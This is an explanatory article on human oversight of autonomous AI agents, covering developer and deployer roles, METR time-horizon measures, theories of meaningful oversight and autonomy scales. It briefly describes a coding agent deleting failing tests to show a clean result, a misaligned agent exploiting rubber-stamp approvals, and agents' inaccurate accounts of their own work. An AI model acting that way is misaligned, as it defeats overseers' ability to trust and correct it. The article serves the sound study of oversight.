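# Frontier AI developers' duties of human oversight over autonomous agents

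## Agents, developers and overseers

Human oversight of AI agents is the supervision by people of AI systems that act on their own. An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, with tools that let it plan and act towards a goal as well as answer questions. The most capable models come from a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Agents that run on these models now write and execute code, carry out research and help in emergencies, and some work for hours or days with little supervision. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the International AI Safety Report, said at the India AI Impact Summit that "having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight", according to *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

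### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. A second program, called a scaffold, turns that text into action. Suppose a technician asks an agent to find out why last night's backup failed and fix the problem. The model writes a short plan and then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for one specific action, here opening the backup log. The scaffold opens the log and adds its contents to the text that the model works from. The log shows that the disk is full, so the model revises its plan and requests a list of the largest files, which the scaffold fetches. The cycle repeats until the model reports success or the run reaches a limit on time or text.

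Every action in that loop passes through the scaffold, so whoever writes the scaffold can use it to supervise the agent. They can make it stop and wait for a person before a deletion, refuse some commands, or keep a record of everything. This control is coarser than it sounds, because a single tool call can run a script that deletes ten thousand files. Errors also carry forward. If the model misreads the log at the second step, it may spend the next forty steps working competently on the wrong problem, and a person who checks at step forty may see nothing odd.

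EU law does not define agents separately. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that takes input from its environment and executes actions that may affect it. It concludes that the Act's existing definitions of a general-purpose AI model and an AI system cover agents, because an agent will typically contain such a model and will itself be such a system. The distinction between model and system matters because one company may have trained the model and another may have assembled the system around it.

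### Who does what

Suppose a bank's programmers use a coding agent built on a model that a frontier developer trained. A start-up wrote the scaffold, chose the tools and sells the product. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into use. The programmer who types in the goal is the user. The team leader who must approve changes before they reach the payment system is the overseer, the person responsible for supervising the agent.

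No one in this chain sees all of it. The developer has tested the model but never sees the bank's systems, and the bank cannot look inside the model. The programmer may not know the agent's standing instructions, since someone else wrote them and the product hides them. *Governance & Regulation*, an online survey of rules for agents, calls the author of such instructions a "shadow principal", because users believe they control the agent when text they cannot read determines much of what it does.

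The product builder and the deployer are worth distinguishing, though the survey treats them as one party. The start-up, as builder, decides what the agent can connect to, while the bank, as deployer, decides which accounts, databases and passwords it gets. According to the survey, deployers make that choice with no outside oversight and no duty to disclose it.

One firm can also hold nearly all of these roles. OpenAI trains models, sells a coding agent called Codex that runs on them, and uses coding agents in its own research. In that research, OpenAI is the developer, product builder and deployer, and the researcher who starts an agent is its user and perhaps its only overseer.

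### Internal use

Internal use means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI, people still set the priorities, choose which ideas and findings to pursue, and decide on scaling, pausing and deployment.

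That leaves the many steps an agent takes to get from a priority to a result. At the heaviest levels of use, agents produce more than anyone can read. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents.

Internal use would be a problem for oversight even at a company with the best intentions. When a bank runs another company's agent, it has its own reasons to catch faults, and it can complain or change supplier. When a developer uses its own agent, there is no outside customer to do this. A company may also run its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, in which case outsiders see least of the most capable agents. Outside measurement does not make up for this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the reference page for the best-known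 measure of what agents can do, covers only public models. Its publisher, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did study Anthropic from the inside in the autumn of 2026. The study suggested that AI might be speeding up the company's progress by a factor of two, but it was published with heavy redactions, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. Any legal duty that begins only when a company sells or releases a model will not cover internal use at all.

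### Autonomy and capability

An agent's capability is how much it can do, and its autonomy is how much it may do without approval. Capability comes from training, and testers can try to measure it, while autonomy is granted by someone who can take it back. A brilliant coding agent has very little autonomy if it runs in a sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems) and needs approval for every command. A mediocre agent with the password to a live customer database has a lot of autonomy and may well be more dangerous. *Governance & Regulation* similarly says that the same model poses very different risks depending on whether it is in a sandbox or has access to someone's email, calendar and financial accounts.

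In practice, people tend to give agents more autonomy as the agents become more capable. Checking each step starts to feel like a waste of time when an agent succeeds more often. Bengio argued, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's report of the summit, that agents that can "work on a problem for you for hours, days" need to be far more reliable before anyone deploys them. Measuring capability can help show how long a task a company could delegate to an agent, but someone still has to decide whether it should.

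### The time horizon

The usual yardstick for an agent's capability is its time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and, for most of the tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

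$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* the agent's chance of success and *β* the steepness of the curve. The 50% horizon is *h*, since at *t = h* the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is shorter. It lies where *(t/h)^β* equals one quarter, so if *β* were 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have a one-hour horizon at 80%.

According to METR, the time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone, as people often assume. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was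 inconsistent on the rest. A supervisor who watches an agent complete one two-hour task therefore learns rather little about whether it will complete the next.

Measured time horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. A later version of the paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks left that were hard enough. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

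The newest figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

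The "working week" figure is uncertain because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal also reports. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain: a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could become anything from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although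 each is a tenfold increase. The trend is thus more certain than any single horizon, and a rule that took effect at a particular number of hours would depend on the less certain of the two.

METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, so they may not represent real work well. In OpenAI's own research, agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help, according to company figures that Udinmwen reported in November 2026. The rate ranged from 79% on checks of training runs to about 25% on complex coding for inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applied the stricter standard of 80% success and calculated that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports these in-house horizons as about 16 minutes at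 OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam's ratios are rough because they depend on horizons inferred from a separate capability index, but other evidence also suggests that agents do less well on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

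The shortfall is clearest on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own staff to use, and the staff found none of them useful, although the newest systems reached "borderline above the bar" and every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Agents with middling success rates are awkward to oversee. An agent that finishes nearly half of its multi-hour jobs unaided still fails at more than half, and the overseer has to check the work to find out which ones failed.

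### Code, research and crises

The question of oversight is most pressing in three kinds of agent work: running code on real systems, research, and crisis response. Running code on real systems includes changing software that other people depend on, moving data, and altering the settings of live servers. Automatic tests catch many mistakes in this work, but those they miss can take effect at once. Research covers both ordinary science and AI research, where an agent may choose and run experiments, analyse the results and, at a frontier developer, help to build the next model. A poor choice of direction may not become apparent for weeks. Crisis response covers outages, cyberattacks and disasters, in which minutes count and waiting for a person's approval itself does harm. These categories overlap, since an agent defending against a cyberattack is also running code on live systems.

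Somebody has to decide who must supervise an autonomous agent, how closely, and who is answerable if nobody does. *Governance & Regulation* lists the developer, the deployer and the user as candidates for responsibility and finds no clear rule for dividing it among them. One early American case suggests that a supplier cannot count on its customers to take the blame. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let a discrimination suit proceed against Workday, which supplies automated tools for screening job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent, in the legal sense, of the employers that used its tools.

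Delegation makes the tracing harder still. One agent can pass part of a job to a second, which passes part of that to a third, each with its own instructions and perhaps a different company behind it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whose work the survey summarises, starts from how the law handles human agents who know more than their employers and may not serve them loyally. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three become less effective when the agent is software that makes decisions no one can interpret, faster than anyone can follow.

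## What makes human oversight meaningful

Meaningful oversight is supervision by someone with the knowledge, information, authority and time to prevent or correct a failure. An organisation can appoint an overseer who lacks these and leave its agents effectively unsupervised. Suppose the team leader at the bank approves every change the coding agent proposes, usually within seconds, because forty more are waiting. The bank's records show a human approval for each change, including the one that switched off a fraud check. Researchers have proposed several versions of the conditions for meaningful oversight, and some doubt that people can meet them at all.

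### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system, and intervene when they see a need, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to give particular people the role and train them for it. A bank, for example, cannot rely on a programmer happening to spot a bad change. Under this definition, oversight works if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

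People can take part in a process without overseeing it. Baum and Laux (2026) offer a causal test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*: would the process produce its output if the person did nothing? If an agent cannot proceed until a team leader clicks "approve", she is part of the process. If the agent proceeds by default and she can stop it, she may be an overseer, but only if she is also prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. One person can hold both positions, though Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps to run a process may lack the distance to criticise it.

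The strict separation Baum and Laux draw is partly a choice of terms. An approver who examines each change and rejects the bad ones serves the purpose of oversight, wherever she sits in the causal chain. But they are right that a mandatory approval, by itself, is little proof of meaningful oversight.

Software that monitors an agent, for example by flagging unusual commands, can help an overseer, but it is not human oversight if no person reads the alerts or can act on them. The term "scalable oversight" can mislead here because it refers to research on how limited human supervision, often with help from AI, can guide systems that may outperform people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production. It also found no literature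 on scaling *human* oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines control as "the ability to exercise oversight over an AI system" and to adjust or halt it if it misbehaves. On this definition, oversight is the use of that ability. Engineers also use "AI control" to mean technical protocols that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them. Such protections can work with no one present. For example, a sandbox still confines an agent while the overseer is asleep.

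Accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, usually applies after the agent has acted. Reading an action log the next day can still be oversight if the reader can undo the damage or change how the agent works from then on. If the reader can only establish who is to blame, reading the log provides accountability but not oversight. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that whoever sets an agent's rules in advance must answer for what it does, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the opportunity to take precautions.

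### Three accounts of meaningful oversight

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory to set out four conditions for overseeing agents. *Knowledge* means understanding realistically what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use, as well as the final result. *Control* means being able to direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's access to data or forbidding certain actions. *Timely intervention* means pausing, redirecting or shutting down the agent, or reversing its actions, before errors compound.

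Intervention depends on the other conditions, since nobody can stop a failure they have not noticed. Yet builders of the agents that Passi and Singh observed mostly emphasised intervention, and sometimes control, over knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh call the result "nominal" oversight, in which the user gets a pause button or a progress report but too little information to act on.

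Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what has to be true of the person. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. An overseer is effective, they argue, if and only if she has all of the following:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
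- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Someone too exhausted to concentrate lacks this, and so does someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university admissions system may have every other qualification and use it to do harm.

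Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, so they summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. An overseer counts as effective if she is effective enough for the task at hand, but they leave open how much is enough.

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

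A system meets the *tracking* condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if they were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were right. A coding agent that deletes failing tests to get a clean result has a similar fault, because it responds to the test results and not to the programmer's reason for wanting the tests to pass, which was to have software that works.

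The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same problem could easily arise when a frontier developer knows its model's weaknesses but a bank accepts responsibility for an agent it does not understand.

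Baum and colleagues have since adapted tracking to agents by distinguishing proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, from distal ones, such as plans and values. In their example, an agent that handles a research leader's email could follow every immediate instruction and still, over hundreds of messages, neglect her commitment to keep unpublished work confidential. Approving each message would defeat the point of having the agent, while periodic reviews would be too coarse to protect that commitment. They therefore want the person in charge to state her distal reasons beforehand, as rules, values and conditions for handing a decision back to her, and to revise them after inspecting what the agent did.

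The three accounts overlap more than their vocabulary suggests:

| What is needed | Passi and Singh | Sterz and colleagues | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | Knowledge | Epistemic access | Tracing |
| Sight of what it is doing | Observation | Epistemic access | No separate condition |
| Power over the outcome | Control and intervention | Causal power | Tracking, partly through design |
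| Time to act | Timely intervention | Implied by causal power and epistemic access | No separate condition |
| Attention | No separate condition | Self-control | Implied by tracing |
| Good motives | No separate condition | Fitting intentions | Not required |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account differs from that of Sterz and colleagues on whether an overseer's motives matter. If an overseer deliberately uses an agent to defraud customers, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have to say that the agent is under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing. They accept the parallel conclusion about a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. Sterz and colleagues would consider her oversight ineffective because her intentions do not fit the role. Their test is better for a safeguard, although an employer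 or regulator will find intentions much harder to check than access rights.

They also differ on whether anyone has to be watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that a person must make a decision shortly before each action. A well-designed environment can provide some of the control, as when separate lanes keep self-driving cars away from cyclists. Their account is therefore easy to apply to an agent that runs overnight, but it is harder to verify that an agent meets it, because someone has to decide which human reasons are relevant and establish how the agent would respond in situations that have not yet arisen.

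### Hard cases

Approval records cannot always show whether a reviewer is doing her job, because a careful reviewer and a careless one will both approve everything if every proposed change is sound. The careful one still provides protection, as Baum and Laux point out, because she would have stopped a defective change. The careless one has causal power, since she could click "reject", but she lacks epistemic access to what she is approving. She may need a different job design if she is bored, or fewer approvals to handle if she is hurried. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors to see who finds them, which is one way to tell the two reviewers apart.

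An expert who sees only a summary of an agent's work has the knowledge to judge it but has not observed it. Giving her the full record does not necessarily help, because it can be too long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents, answered a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. Longer work needs some kind of summary, and Sterz and colleagues do not demand perfect knowledge. But the summary has to include anything that would have changed the expert's decision, and she cannot tell from the summary alone whether it does. If the agent wrote it, she has further reason for doubt, because agents' accounts of their own work can be incomplete or wrong. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a warning sign being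 available, the overseer noticing it, and her interpreting it correctly. Expertise helps her notice and interpret warning signs, but only if the summary includes them.

A stop button pressed too late fails the condition of timely intervention even if the button works perfectly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a design rule for this: detection and intervention must be faster than the system's safety-relevant actions. If they are not, the system must slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until the overseers can keep up. Put as an inequality,

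$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

where *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time from the start of an action until its damage is irreversible. If a script can wipe a customer database in eight seconds and the overseer needs twenty to read the alert, a better button is no use. Keeping deleted records recoverable for a day would be.

In the case of the late stop, tracing also lets us assign responsibility to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, responsibility for the lost database may lie with the manager who permitted the agent to delete records at that speed, knowing that nobody could react in time.

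An overseer who may not overrule the agent can only watch. Sterz and colleagues call her options "pseudo-options" if the buttons are broken or the organisation ignores her use of them. An unattractive option, such as a button that halts a whole production line, still gives her real power. Many workplaces probably fall somewhere between the two. For example, an overseer may have formal permission to overrule but have to write a report each time she does so and none when she approves. Sterz and colleagues observe that having to justify herself could make her more attentive, or could stop her from overruling an output she knows is wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires legal authority to override high-risk systems, but that authority does not determine which effect the reporting requirement has.

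### Whether people can do the job

The more serious objection is that people may fail even when they have the right information and authority. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to take over. The operator then has to step in, with little recent practice, in the rare and difficult situations that the automation could not handle.

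A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues explain that this is especially likely when a system is usually right, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. After a long enough period without problems, people can develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

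When an agent becomes more reliable, its overseer may pay less attention, which can cancel out the improvement. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of its tasks and an alert overseer catches 80% of them, so 2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If a better model halves the error rate to 5% but the overseer relaxes and catches only half of the errors, 2.5% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. These numbers are invented, and a large enough gain in reliability would outweigh the lost attention. But a developer cannot measure the agent and the overseer separately and assume that the combination is safer.

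Baum and Laux cite experiments in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people algorithmic risk assessments to use in their decisions. The assessments systematically altered the decisions, and in some cases made them worse or less fair, even though the people formally had the final say. One likely mechanism is anchoring, in which a judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that fit it. Experiments have also found that people make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, citing other studies in which operators did catch a system's errors.

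In 2022, Green applied the criticism to policy. By Sterz and colleagues' account, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restricted fully automated decisions or called for human discretion. Green objected that there was little evidence that people could reliably supervise algorithms in the way these policies assumed, and that requiring oversight anyway could make things worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. He argued that institutions should have to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight as a safeguard. This shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to use the system, which seems right, since they claim that human oversight makes it safe.

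When oversight fails, the overseer may still take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Passi and Singh apply it to people who are formally accountable for an agent's work but can no longer see how it made its decisions. They point to OpenAI's 2025 announcement of a ChatGPT agent, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because they could interrupt the agent and would have to approve important actions. On Sterz and colleagues' account, a user who could not have known that something was going wrong is not morally responsible for failing to prevent it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts may find it hard to enforce legal responsibility against people who lacked the relevant control.

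### Erosion of the overseer's skill

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge in claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer", so that supervision gets worse the longer someone does it. They argue, roughly, that an agent produces more material than its user can review and keeps asking for approval, so the user, who also has their own work to finish, stops reading closely. The user also gets less practice at the underlying task and so becomes worse at recognising mistakes. If developers then treat the user's approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the next model may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that users scrutinise even less.

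Some of the steps have more evidence than others. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reviews other research and has no new data. As evidence for the loss of skill, it cites an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopy, and an EEG study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those findings are a reason for concern, but neither group was supervising an agent. An observational study also can't rule out other explanations for a decline.

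The evidence on agents is more directly relevant but supports less of the argument. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, whose study Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that the experienced software developers they studied assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that experts take shortcuts, but showing that their skill declined would require measuring the same people repeatedly over months. Developers have also described the work as tedious.

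The training loop is the least established part, and Mitchell and colleagues label it "potential". Some of its components have support, including research in which people preferred models that flattered them. But the paper does not demonstrate the complete loop, in which an overseer tires and a model learns to exploit the tiredness.

One counterargument is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while it carries out a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The distinction is fair, but it does not establish that overseers' skills will inevitably decline. The safest conclusion is that a company should test whether an expert overseer is still as good after two years of supervising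 agents, rather than assume that she is.

### Designing the job for oversight

If people fail at oversight because of how organisations set up the job, then better interfaces, training and workloads might fix much of the problem. Experiments offer some support for this. According to Sterz and colleagues, people anchor less on an AI's answer if they first think about the case for a while or record their own judgment. They also report that people like such systems less, which is awkward for a company that sells agents on convenience.

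Another method gives people only the cases where their judgment is likely to help. In conformal prediction, a system returns a set of possible answers *C(x)* for each case *x*, built so that

$$\Pr\big(y\in C(x)\big)\geq 1-\alpha$$

where *y* is the correct answer and *α* is an error rate chosen in advance. If the set contains a single answer, the system goes ahead without a person. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues report that on certain tasks this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate. It suits problems with a fixed list of answers, such as classifying an image. An agent's plan for repairing a server has no such list, so the guarantee does not carry over directly.

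Training can help too, especially if it exposes people to a system's mistakes before they encounter them on the job. To keep skills from fading, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work, so that one tired person is not the only safeguard. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which combines workshops with research on job design, suggests that making the role more motivating could encourage the intentions that good oversight needs. Overseers should also not gain when the agent's output is approved. Where this conflict of interest is unavoidable, Baum and Laux suggest having an independent person at another level review patterns across many decisions.

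Planting errors for overseers to catch can show whether oversight is working. An overseer who misses several might need a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results in performance reviews. Overseers may also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

These remedies answer the claim that people are bound to fail, but do not meet Green's demand for evidence. Sterz and colleagues note his finding that training and confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits, and Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents. A developer or deployer that relies on an overseer would need to test that person on failures like those the agent produces, using the actual interface and workload. It would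 also have to accept slower approvals, practice without AI and extra staff, which use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

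## Levels of human supervision

The same model can power an agent that asks permission before every command or one that works overnight without supervision. Researchers describe this difference with numbered scales of autonomy or supervision, which now exist for fields as varied as cars and disaster mapping. The scales measure different things, so "level 3" means little unless the scale is specified.

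### From undersea vehicles to agents

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation for controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. The middle levels are the most useful for agents. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the person approves, so the work stops if the operator falls asleep. At level 6 the computer carries out the action unless the person vetoes it in time, so the work continues even if the operator is asleep.

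Sheridan refined the idea in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. They pointed out that a designer can automate gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting to different degrees, so a single number can't always describe how automated a system is. For example, an agent that investigates a server fault might collect the logs and diagnose the fault by itself but leave a person to choose the repair and carry it out.

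Single-number scales remain popular, partly because rules can refer to them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that regulation can be based on. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has a six-step scale for agents, on which a level 3 agent works alone under some conditions and decides for itself when to hand control back. This relies heavily on the agent recognising when it can't handle a situation.

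### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes a person's position relative to the "loop", the agent's cycle of actions and results. A person is *in the loop* if the agent cannot take a given action until she approves it. She is *on the loop* if the agent acts by itself while she watches and can step in. People are *out of the loop* if nobody watches the agent act, though someone may review the result afterwards.

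These terms apply to particular actions, so all of them can be true of one agent on the same day. It might need approval for payments, update a spreadsheet while someone watches, and sort files overnight unsupervised. Whether a human is on the loop or out of it depends on the person as well as the software. If the only overseer goes to lunch, the agent is running unsupervised, even if the company's policy classifies it as supervised.

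### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They therefore name each level after the user's role. To show that the level is a design decision, they imagine giving one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, the same request at every level. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

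1. *Operator.* The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. It may suggest a search query or complete a line of code, but it does not act on a suggestion until the user accepts it.
2. *Collaborator.* The user and the agent both plan, divide up the tasks and work in parallel. In the example, the user delegates the reading and keeps the data analysis. The user can edit the agent's plan and output, and can take over its work at any time.
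3. *Consultant.* The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. *Approver.* The agent contacts the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs a password, or wants to take a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. The agent displays its plan but does not ask for comments on it.
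5. *Observer.* The agent makes every decision and finds its own way around obstacles. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but cannot change the agent's course.

Levels 3 and 4 differ most clearly when the agent is about to write its report. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants, whereas at level 4 it has already chosen a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks only for confirmation. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They acknowledge that level 4 is weak because somebody, or the agent itself, has to know reliably which actions are consequential. Users who mostly click "yes" may also stop reading, and a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain approval for risky actions.

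An approver is in the loop for the actions on her list and, at best, on the loop for all other actions. An observer is on the loop only while she is reading the log.

The same role name can mean different things on different scales. On the scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), one of several compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI, which takes on a substantive role only when a person invokes it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent leads. Morris and colleagues also suggest that higher levels become possible as AI advances, whereas Feng and colleagues let the developer choose the level, however capable the agent is.

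### A database migration at each level

Suppose a company wants an agent to move its customer database to a new system over two days. The agent copies the records, converts them to the new format and checks the result. On the second evening it switches the company's website to the new system and then deletes the old database. A database administrator supervises the work.

| Her role | What she sees | What she decides | What she can still undo |
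|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every script before it runs | The plan and each step | Any step before the deletion, which happens only if she starts it |
| Collaborator | A shared plan and the agent's work in progress | Who does what, and any change to the agent's work | Any step before the deletion, by taking over and redoing it |
| Consultant | The plan, the agent's progress and its questions | Her answers, and the changes she requests | Earlier steps, by pausing the agent and having it redo them |
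| Approver | The plan, for information, and requests for approval | Whether to allow the switch and the deletion | The copying, until she approves the deletion |
| Observer | The activity log | Whether to press the off switch | Whatever the old database or a backup can restore |

Suppose that some married couples in the database share an email address, and that the agent's conversion rule would merge each couple into one customer. As operator, the administrator would have a good chance of noticing the rule, since she reads the script before running it. As collaborator, she might have kept the matching of customers for herself because she knows the data. As consultant, she depends on the agent to ask her about the shared addresses, and it won't ask if it takes them for ordinary duplicates.

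As approver, she does not hear about the rule, because merging records is not on the list of actions she must approve. On the second evening she receives a request to switch the website over, with a note that all checks have passed. If the request also includes the 2% fall in the number of customers, she may ask why, refuse, and lose a day. If she approves, couples start placing orders under merged accounts, and someone will have to separate those orders by hand, even though the old database still exists. As observer, she could notice the merging in the log and stop the agent, but that would not reverse anything it had already done. Stopping it during the switchover might leave half the website on each system.

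How much the supervisor can undo depends at least as much on how the company sets up the job as on her level. If the company keeps the old database for a month where the agent cannot access it, even an observer can recover every original record. That precaution may well protect customers more than moving the agent down a level.

### Permissions, workload and who the user is

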